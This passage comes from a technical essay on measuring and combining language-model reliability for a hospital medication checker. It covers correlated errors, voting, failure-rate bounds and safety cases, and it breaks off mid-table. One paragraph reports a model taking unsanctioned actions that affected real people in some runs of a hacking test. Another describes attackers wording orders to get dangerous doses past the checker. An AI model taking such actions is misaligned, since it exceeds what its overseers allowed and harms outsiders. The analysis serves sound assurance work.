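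One geometry mistake caused most of these failures. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs from several agents, in all three languages, contained this mistake. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

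Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for single programs to 131 across every possible group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173. A vote removes a fault that only one member has, but two members with the same geometry mistake outvote the third. As a result, 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

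### Inputs that are difficult for every version

Separate teams can fail together without any contact between them, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on input x when it comes at random from all the versions that separate teams might write. Two such versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the operational profile, this gives

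P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In the interceptor experiment, θ is close to zero for most inputs and much higher for certain obtuse triangles, so failures coincide even though the programmers did not copy each other.

This is the same formula as for two runs of one model, with θ in place of p(x). So if a second company's model has the same probability of failing on each medication order as the first, running it is no better than running the first model again.

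Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to versions that come from deliberately different development methods. Each method then has its own θ, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so versions with different weaknesses can fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose a second medication checker has the same mixture of failure rates as the first, with an average of 5.2%, but not necessarily on the same orders:

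| Orders that the second model finds difficult | Both models wrong |
|---|---|
| The same ones as the first model | 2.5% |
| Unrelated to those of the first model | 0.27% |
| Only ones that the first model finds easy | 0.09% |

All three rows have the same average failure rates, so a hospital cannot tell from two suppliers' accuracy figures which row applies to it.

### How many votes a panel is worth

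The effective number of votes is how many independent voters would give as much information as a set of correlated ones. If each of n votes has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the average vote has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent votes would need only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members to reach the same variance. Nine judges are worth two votes when 1 + 8ρ = 4.5, which makes ρ about 0.44. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at that correlation even a hundred judges would be worth less than 2.3 votes.

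The formula also applies to repeated runs of one model. Two runs of the medication checker on the same order have a correlation of 0.46, so five runs are equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the tests asked about the relation between short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. RewardBench asked which of two responses was better. Each test had 1,000 items:

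| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones reached 94% accuracy. All nine real judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Rewording the prompt and changing the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between judges from 0.39 to 0.46. More elaborate voting methods helped little. The best stable method closed about a tenth of the gap to the simulated independent judges, and only on one test.

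Human disagreement, which is common on these items, doesn't seem to fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. The last column is more open to objection, because Kohli identified the best judge from the same answers used to score it, while a hospital would have to choose its model before seeing the results.

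### Agreement on the wrong answer

Models often choose the same wrong answer even when a question has several, so users don't get the warning that disagreement would provide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of benchmarks and 71 on another. In the most striking pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. More accurate models agreed more on their errors.

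*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors for the vote's poor result. Unequal ability probably contributed too, because the weakest model, at 57.7%, counted as much in the vote as the best. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of 74.6%. For a hospital that cannot find out which model is best, voting would have been a reasonable choice.

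They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

The medication checker has only two verdicts, so any two models that are wrong about an order necessarily agree.

### Where shared errors come from

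Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If many web pages repeat an outdated maximum dose for a drug, several models may learn it. Some models are also built from the same earlier model. Meta developed one of its image-reading Llama models from a text-only one, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a closely related pair of this kind gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation, which can pass on the other model's mistakes. A customer may have no way of knowing that two products are related in these ways.

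The task itself can cause failures across different models. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity in the interceptor specification about how to measure an angle. Similarly, if the hospital's standing instructions do not define "severe" kidney disease, every model that receives them has to guess.

Some shared failures come from errors in the test. All 15 models missed five of the questions on Colombian law. One referred to a resolution that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and another concerned a point that legal scholars dispute. On a sixth question, which only one model got right, an answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". Items that nearly every model fails therefore need the same expert check as items that one model persistently fails.

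Models that fail on different inputs may still make the same underlying error. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of calculating from totals, such as the grid's dimensions, instead of checking where the values were. Low overlap between failures on the tests therefore does not guarantee low overlap on new inputs.

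### Which differences between models help

Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They measured the improvement from having five programs vote, as a percentage of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The figure was 24% for programs from a single model and 44% for programs from at least two models. Mixing languages raised it from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts only from 42% to 44%. These percentages assume that every test of a program is equally difficult, which makes independence look more attainable than it is.

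Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. No combination did better than the best single model. The most reliable pair of models reached 97%, but GPT-OSS, one of the two, reached 98% alone.

Stronger models had more distinctive failures in this study. This could be true alongside the finding that accurate models agree more on their errors, because the two studies used different measures. Nogueira and colleagues counted whether programs failed the same tests, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared two models' answers when both were wrong. Strong models could fail together less often and still give the same answer when they do.

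Choosing models from different developers is an obvious way to reduce overlap, but a small one. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), 15 open models judged whether statements were true. With one method of reading each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. The reason is that joint failure depends on accuracy as well as correlation:

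P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. Suppose the hospital replaces a second run of the medication checker with a different model, which lowers ρ from 0.46 to 0.26. If the new model also fails on 5.2% of orders, both are wrong 1.6% of the time instead of 2.5%. If it fails on 10%, both are wrong 2.3% of the time, and most of the benefit is gone.

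Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same trade-off in majority voting. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. But when Chen chose models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average. On a mathematics test the advantage was 2 points, which could be due to chance.

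Counting families instead of models has a similar drawback. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found that together they were worth about three independent votes. Giving each of the eight families one vote corrected the answer on about a quarter of the questions where the best model was right and the majority wrong. Such questions made up only 2.5% of the total, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the much larger group of easy questions, which cancelled the gain. Versions that also weighted models by accuracy gained 0.2 to 2.5 points overall.

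An assessor can also select for diversity directly. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, add models one at a time, choosing whichever contributes the most new information about the right answer. On three tests, one of them made up of medical exam questions, this beat simply taking the most accurate models. They also prove that, under a standard statistical model of correlated errors, no number of voters can bring the error below

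Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where ε is each model's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between hidden variables that determine whether each model fails. If every model is wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the limit is about 3.5%.

That method needs questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou avoid this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) by comparing the models' ordinary writing. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than separately, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose responses had less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for having less in common gave about 10% fewer wrong answers and slightly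 more right answers than equally capable groups.

Part of that improvement would not carry over to the medication checker. In the benchmark tests, a group gave no answer unless three members agreed, so more varied errors could turn a wrong answer into no answer. The checker's five voters choose between two verdicts, so at least three always agree and the group always gives an answer.

Another approach keeps the models but replaces majority voting. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) find the step where the models' reasoning diverges and have another model compare the evidence on each side. With small models, this was about 3 points more accurate than majority voting. The method depends on at least one model having reasoned correctly, and on the judging model not sharing the others' mistake.

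### Measuring joint failure before claiming a benefit

An assessor who wants to credit a second model should run both models on the same orders and count how often both are wrong. The fair comparison is with a second run of the first model, because that separates the effect of diversity from the effect of simply asking twice. In this invented result for 1,000 orders, both models have a failure rate of 5.2%:

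| Outcome | First model, run twice | First and second models |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 25 | 18 |
| Exactly one wrong | 54 | 68 |
| Both right | 921 | 914 |

If a pharmacist reviews every disagreement and decides correctly, adding the second model reduces wrong verdicts from 25 to 18 but requires 14 more reviews. If the two models failed independently, only about 3 wrong verdicts would remain, so a safety case based on multiplying their failure rates would understate the remaining risk by a factor of more than six. The drop from 25 to 18 is also small enough to be chance, and the assessor would need more orders to be confident that the second model helps at all.

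Running each model several times makes the estimate more precise. For each order, the assessor multiplies the two models' observed failure rates, then averages the products across orders. Unlike with repeated runs of one model, the assessor doesn't need to count pairs, because the two rates come from separate runs. If an earlier test guided the choice of the second model, the assessor should use fresh orders.

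With three or more models, the failures of a majority vote have to be counted directly, because pairwise figures do not determine them. Suppose three models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 orders, and each pair is wrong together on 20. If all three models are wrong on the same 20 orders, the vote fails on 20. If each pair shares a different 20, the vote fails on 60, even though all three models are never wrong on the same order. In both cases, the correlation between every pair is 0.11 and the effective number of votes is 2.5.

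A system that returns one of its models' answers cannot be right on a question that every model gets wrong. In Chen's largest pool, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted. The best model scored 83.6%, so choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one could have added about 11 points. In a smaller pool, however, four automatic methods for choosing a model for each question captured almost none of the possible gain.

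This ceiling is not very informative about tasks with few possible answers. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models tested chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, all the models failed on the same 10. Lucky guesses can hide shared ignorance, and they are more likely when the only answers are "accept" and "flag".

Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without an answer key by presenting models with each statement and its opposite. For an order, the assessor could ask each model whether the dose is within the limit and, in a separate run, whether it exceeds it. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have certainly shared an error. The method misses every case in which both models answer both questions wrongly, so it gives only a minimum number of shared errors.

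Testing cannot establish that failures are independent when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They also found the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

### Checks of another kind

Unlike a second language model, which works in much the same way as the first, a dose-checking program uses a table of maximum doses. It looks up the limit for the drug and the patient's kidney function, and blocks the order if the dose is too high. It cannot misread "CKD 4" in a doctor's note because it never reads the note.

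| | Second language model | Dose table |
|---|---|---|
| Understands free text | Yes | No |
| Gives the same verdict every time | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Likely gaps | Orders that both models find difficult | Missing drugs, mistyped limits, dangers unrelated to dose |
| How to find the gaps | Test many orders | Read the entries |

Suppose 30 of the checker's 52 wrong verdicts per 1,000 orders are accepted overdoses, and 24 of these exceed a limit in the table. The table blocks all 24 on every run, whether the model accepts them 30% or 95% of the time. The other 6 might be doses that are dangerous only in combination with another drug. The table doesn't catch those or the remaining 22 wrong verdicts, but a second model might catch some of them. The table is the stronger check for overdoses that exceed its limits, and a pharmacist can verify those limits one by one.

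Programmers who use language models have a similar tool, the type checker, which tests whether the parts of a program fit together. It rejects a program that passes the text "40 mg" to a function that expects a number, but accepts one that passes 40 when the correct limit is 4. The Rust programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had all passed a strict compiler, which includes a type checker, and some still computed the wrong circle. To catch that mistake, a developer needs to check the result itself, for example with a slow but simple search for a smaller circle that still encloses the three points.

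A check of another kind can still share a cause of failure with the model. If a nurse records a child's weight in pounds in a field for kilograms, the model and the check against the dose-limit table both use the wrong weight. If the hospital copies the table into the model's instructions, a mistyped limit can make both checks wrong. The hospital can reduce these shared causes of failure by giving the model a separate source of dose limits and having the software reject implausible weights before either check begins. The software should also send any order for a drug missing from the table to a pharmacist, since otherwise a gap in the table counts as approval.

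## Estimating a failure rate from test results

Whatever combination of model, votes and dose table the hospital settles on, its assessor has to state how often the system will fail and show that the tests support that number. IEC 61508 sets its targets as safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a safety function that acts only on demand, each level is a band of failure probabilities. The last two columns come from Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. They give the number of demands in a row that the system has to handle without failure before an assessor can claim the upper end of the band:

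| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

These numbers come from the formula for clean runs of one order, applied to independent demands instead of repeats. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻ˣ takes about 3 × 10ˣ failure-free demands at 95% confidence, or 4.6 × 10ˣ at 99%. At 95% confidence, a system with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻ˣ would pass the test only about one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

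A demand is an occasion when the function has to act, so for the medication checker it is an order that the model should flag. If 100 of every 1,000 orders are harmful and the checker accepts 30 of them, it fails on 30% of demands, which is too often even for SIL 1. Dividing by all 1,000 orders gives 3%, which falls within SIL 1 only because it wrongly counts the 900 harmless orders as demands.

The on-demand bands also apply only to functions that have to act no more than once a year. For functions that act more often, IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The least strict limit, for SIL 1, is one in 100,000 hours. At 40 orders an hour, the checker could accept only one harmful order in every 4 million orders. To show this at 95% confidence, the assessor would need 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of the hospital's orders without the checker accepting a harmful one.

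Ladkin points out that the standard sets these figures for complete safety functions, with random failures in mind, and sets none explicitly for software. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, their paper on the annex to IEC 61508, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue that the software still inherits a numerical requirement from the safety function. They know of very few cases in which anyone has convincingly shown an assessor that software met such a requirement.

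### When the test includes failures

A test with a few failures can still support a bound on the failure rate, but it needs more demands. If the assessor plans a test of about 4,740 demands and sees one failure, the result supports a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. With no failures, 3,000 demands would be enough. If the developer corrects the model after a failure, the count of demands restarts at zero because the corrected model is a different system.

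An estimate without an interval can mislead in either direction. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an estimated rate of 0.003, which alone does not show how confidently an assessor can say that the true rate is above 0.001. Three failures in 1,000 independent orders give an exact 95% interval of 0.0006 to 0.0087, so the true rate could be above or below 0.001.

The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on how it is calculated. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, but warns that this bound is very conservative. With no failures in 300 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 7.1%, while the exact calculation gives 1%. A developer who relied on the looser bound could waste a lot of money retraining a model that was already good enough.

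### The urn model

All of these calculations treat testing as drawing balls from an urn. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes an urn of white and black balls, where white stands for success and black for failure. Someone draws a ball at random, records its color, puts it back and stirs. Because the ball is returned each time, the chance of drawing black stays the same, and no draw affects the next.

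To represent software, each ball is labeled with an input. An order that makes up 1% of the operational profile is on 1% of the balls. For the hand-written dose checker, all the balls with the same label have the same color, but for the language model, three in every ten balls labeled with the kidney patient's order are black.

Ladkin and Littlewood require the program to be deterministic, which would exclude a language model that samples its answers. But the calculation needs only independent draws with a constant chance of drawing a black ball, and balls with the same label need not share a color. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* suggests handling a random step by splitting the program at that step, and warns that many random steps would produce too many combinations. An assessor who only counts wrong verdicts does not need to split the program.

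### Whether a language model meets the conditions

**The operational profile.** In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) define statistical testing as testing in which each case is as likely to occur as in actual use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions of cases in testing and in use be identical. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. The supplier's records don't contain that input. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software fails each time, even though the two distributions differ only at that input.

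The abbreviation "CKD 4" could have the same effect on the medication checker. How much a mismatch matters depends on the failure rate being claimed. If 1% of the hospital's orders are of a new kind and the rest stay the same, the failure rate can rise by at most one percentage point. A rise that large would matter little if the claimed rate were 10%, but it would take a rate of 0.1% to about 1.1%.

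Larger differences between users can change the result substantially. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If four-fifths of a user's tasks resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the user would see about 84% success. Reversing those proportions would give about 62%.

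Failures may not be independent even when each order gets a fresh session and random seed, because a busy server can make them cluster. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn that in the worst case even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, and they derive bounds that allow for this correlation.

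**An unchanged system.** Zhao's list of what has to stay fixed includes the weights, prompt and sampling settings, as well as document retrieval, filters, caching and routing. Hidden dependencies are another danger. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

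**Detection of every failure.** *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes a blind person who draws the balls and reports a color at random, so the reports give no information about the urn. If a grader misses half of the checker's wrong verdicts but never marks a correct one as wrong, the bound after 300 apparently clean orders is about 2% instead of 1%. Even an assessor who knows how many failures occurred may not know whether they were false negatives or false positives. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives conservative bounds on the total failure probability for assessors who know this and for those who are unsure.

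### Counting runs instead of orders

The medication test ran each of 1,000 orders 20 times and found a failure rate of 5.2%. Runs of the same order had a correlation of 0.46, so by the formula for correlated votes, 20 runs of one order carry as much information as 2.06 independent runs. The whole test therefore carries about as much information as 2,060 independent orders, and the correct interval around the failure rate is 4.2% to 6.2%. Treating all 20,000 trials as independent would give an interval of 4.9% to 5.5%, which is too narrow.

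The mistake is more serious when the test has no failures. Suppose an improved checker passes all 20,000 runs. Treating them as independent gives a bound of 0.015%, which is in the SIL 3 band. But if every remaining failure is persistent, the 19 extra runs of each order add no information, and the bound from 1,000 orders is 0.3%, which is in the SIL 2 band. The assessor cannot estimate the correlation because there are no failures to estimate it from, so the safe course is to count distinct orders.

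Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, show how much this can change a result. They had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. Three calls failed for technical reasons, so the effective number of tests was somewhere between 9 and 267. Gemini 2.5 Flash's seven failures all came from one chemical. The researchers calculated a range of estimated failure rates for each model and for a majority vote:

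| | Counting each run | Counting each chemical once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, the best model | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 34% |
| Vote among all three models | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 41% |

Counted by run, the best model looks better than the vote. Counted by chemical, the evidence cannot separate them.

A prompt run on several models is still only one input. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 combinations of prompt and model, and a failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. If each prompt went to all four models tested, there were only 151 prompts, and if prompts that make one model fail also make the others fail, the bound is closer to 2%.

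One way to avoid the error is to resample whole inputs when calculating the interval. Broadwater did this for the 9,000 answers to 90 safety prompts by drawing random sets of prompts and keeping all the answers to each prompt together.

### Why testing cannot support very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor can conclude from a perfect test. They were concerned with requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in airliners. Suppose the software has run for t₀ hours without failure, and the assessor starts with no opinion about its failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is

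t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Software that has run for some time without failing thus has an even chance of running as long again without failing. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would first have to watch the software run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The same reasoning gives nearly the same result for separate demands. After 1,000 different orders without a wrong verdict, there is about a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 without one. A hospital with 40 orders an hour would process those next 1,000 in roughly a day.

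Bayesian methods let the assessor include other evidence in a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs before the test. But a short test changes a strong prior very little. Littlewood and Strigini considered a case where the software must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours and has passed a 1,000-hour test. In one of their examples, an assessor who ends up satisfied must have started with a 46% belief that the software would last that long, so the test added only 4 percentage points.

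Attempts to find better sources of prior belief have produced only modest help. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an assessor with no other information should still give it a 1 in 12 chance of failing next time. Removing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

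Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* that the lowest failure probability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They rejected some engineers' reading of the 1993 paper, that nobody can ever show a probability below about 1 in 10,000. Cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, but it is then uncertain whether the test equipment and the method of judging results are correct. The medication checker has this problem, since pharmacists can't feasibly agree on the correct verdicts for the 3 million orders it could be run on.

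For language models, the choice of prior is especially hard to defend. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, therefore use a whole set of priors and report the range of results. To see what this does, compare an assessor who starts with no opinion about the medication checker with one who starts out expecting one failure in 1,000 orders:

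| Distinct orders without failure | Expected failure rate, no opinion | Expected failure rate, optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.009% |

After ten orders, the answer is almost entirely opinion. After 10,000, the prior hardly matters.

Results for an earlier version of the model can inform a prior. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small improvements can build up trust, provided the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. But retraining a language model can change all its weights at once, so good results for the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

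A more promising use of prior evidence is to pair the complex system with a very simple one. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* considers a simple backup that might be perfect, meaning that it never fails. If the complex system fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup is imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in a million, not counting failures from common causes. The two numbers can be multiplied because the second is the chance that the backup contains any fault, not how often it fails. The example adds 1 in 100,000 for common causes, which gives a total of about 1.1 in 100,000. The hospital's dose table could serve as the backup for overdoses above its limits, but wrong weights in the patient records would probably account for most of the total.

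### More repeats or more orders

New orders improve the estimate of the average failure rate more than repeats do, as the earlier split of the variance showed. If the assessor makes T runs in total, with M runs per order, the variance of that estimate is

(M × Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]) / T.

It is lowest when M is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for a different statistic, and adds the condition that new prompts require no extra resources.

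In a hospital they do cost extra, because a pharmacist has to settle the correct verdict. If a new order costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per order is

√(c × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p)).

For the medication checker, with c at 100, this is about 11 runs per order. With a budget worth 100,000 runs, the assessor could test 990 orders once each, with a standard error of 0.71 percentage points, or 900 orders 11 times each, with a standard error of 0.53 points.

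Experiments mostly support spending money on varied questions, wordings and judges rather than on repeated calls. When Messing estimated a model's MMLU score, making every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that used new questions until they ran out, then new wordings of the instructions. On a safety benchmark graded by other models, using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

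In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) argue for repeating some tasks. They wanted to estimate a model's average score over five planned runs of each of 880 coding tasks, using only 1,100 of those runs. Running each task once can give exactly the right score, but the evaluator can't tell whether the other four runs would agree. They therefore ran every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. In 15 of 16 cases, this gave narrower intervals on average than choosing the 1,100 runs at random, and the median reduction in width was 31%.

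Their interval describes those 880 tasks, but a hospital wants to know about orders it has not seen. If the assessor draws orders at random and runs the model once on each, the results reflect both sources of variation, so the assessor can calculate a valid interval without repeats.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An average failure rate applies to orders that follow the operational profile. It is a poor guide to the chances of someone trying to get a dangerous order accepted, who can choose the order and its wording. The improved checker fails on 20% of orders containing "CKD 4" and on no others, and 0.2% is a correct estimate of its average failure rate under the operational profile. An attacker who knows about the weakness adds the abbreviation to every order, and then has a 20% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

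More random testing does not solve the problem. If one order in a million contains a phrase that always defeats the checker, a random test of 3,000 orders has only a 0.3% chance of including it. The test would correctly support a failure rate below 0.1%, but anyone who learned the phrase could get past the checker every time. Ladkin and Littlewood likewise point out that an insider who knew the right input could use the maintenance mode to disable the software almost continually.

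Broadwater predicts how many failures a service will have by multiplying its measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, and excludes adaptive and adversarial use from that calculation. Zhao also separates security from reliability, and recommends adversarial testing together with reasoning about the worst case. For the medication checker, the useful questions are how high p(x) gets on the worst order an attacker could find, how much work finding that order takes, and how many attempts the hospital allows. Adding the dose table changes those answers more than lowering the average failure rate would, because the table blocks any dose above its limit however the attacker words the note.

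## Writing the safety case

Suppose the hospital will accept no more than one wrong verdict per 1,000 orders. This limit covers wrong acceptances and wrong flags, but not the pharmacists' decisions on orders the system refers to them. The checker currently gives 52 wrong verdicts per 1,000. Its safety case needs separate arguments for intermittent and persistent failures.

### Claims about intermittent failures

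The safety case starts with a bound on the failure rate at the settings the hospital will use, including the model version, prompt and temperature. It then specifies how many repeated runs the software makes, whether each has a fresh seed, how the software handles garbled answers and which results go to a pharmacist. Finally, it shows that this scheme works for the measured distribution of p(x), not just for its average.

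The average p(x) can be badly misleading. If every order had a p(x) of 0.052, a majority vote of five would fail on 0.13% of orders, close to the target. The real checker has the same average, but its vote fails on 3.3% of orders, about 25 times as many. The assessor can estimate the vote's failure rate from the existing test by calculating how often five of the 20 stored runs of each order would produce a wrong majority. The complete scheme also needs a test on new orders, because the stored runs would not reveal a mistake such as reusing one seed for all five votes.

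Voting across runs cannot undo an action the model has already taken, so when the failure is an action, the safety case has to bound the failure rate of single runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the true rate was probably between 10% and 36%. At the observed rate, a tester who made three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing no such action.

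### Claims about persistent failures

For persistent failures, the case needs a record of how the assessor searched for triggers, and a response to each cluster of failures found. Suppose the search gives these results for the 20 orders in 1,000 that the checker gets wrong nearly every time:

| Cluster | Orders per 1,000 | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated kidney diagnosis | 14 | Writing the diagnosis in full stops the failure | A program expands the abbreviation before the model reads the order |
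| Dialysis patients | 5 | No cause found, but every failing order is for a dialysis patient | The software sends all dialysis orders to a pharmacist |
| Unexplained | 1 | Nothing in common with the others | The dose table blocks the order if the dose exceeds a limit |

Each response needs its own evidence. For the abbreviation, the assessor needs to make substitutions in both directions and then run new orders that contain it. For dialysis, the assessor has not found a cause, so they must show that the boundary is in the right place. Patients with severe kidney disease who are not on dialysis are the obvious group to test. If 300 different orders for them produce no persistent failures, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such orders fail persistently.

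The software must also be able to check the boundary before the model runs, for instance by reading a field in the patient's record. If 10 orders in 1,000 are for dialysis patients, the restriction also excludes five that the model usually gets right.

### Meeting a target and removing faults

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a safety case for AI components with two branches. One branch is the argument that the component meets a numerical target, and the other is the argument that its developers avoided and removed faults as far as reasonably practicable.

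Software fails systematically, but some faults will remain in any trained model and will add to the failure rate of the whole safety function. Careful construction and analysis can remove faults, but they do not show how often the remaining ones will cause failures. That evidence has to come from testing and operation.

The second branch matters when the target is easy to meet. Kläs and colleagues imagine a warning about a risk so small that nobody had addressed it before. Even an unreliable warning would be better than none, so the developers could meet the target while leaving in faults they could easily have removed.

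Each branch covers both kinds of failure. A persistent failure counts towards the numerical target, and lowering p(x) from 0.30 to 0.02 is part of removing faults.

Their worked example is a car's stop-sign detector, which must miss a sign without warning less than 0.2% of the time. At 99.99% confidence, a test on 100,000 images of stop signs has to produce fewer than 149 misses. They then adjust the failure rate that the test must support:

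| Consideration, added to those above | Rate the test must support |
|---|---|
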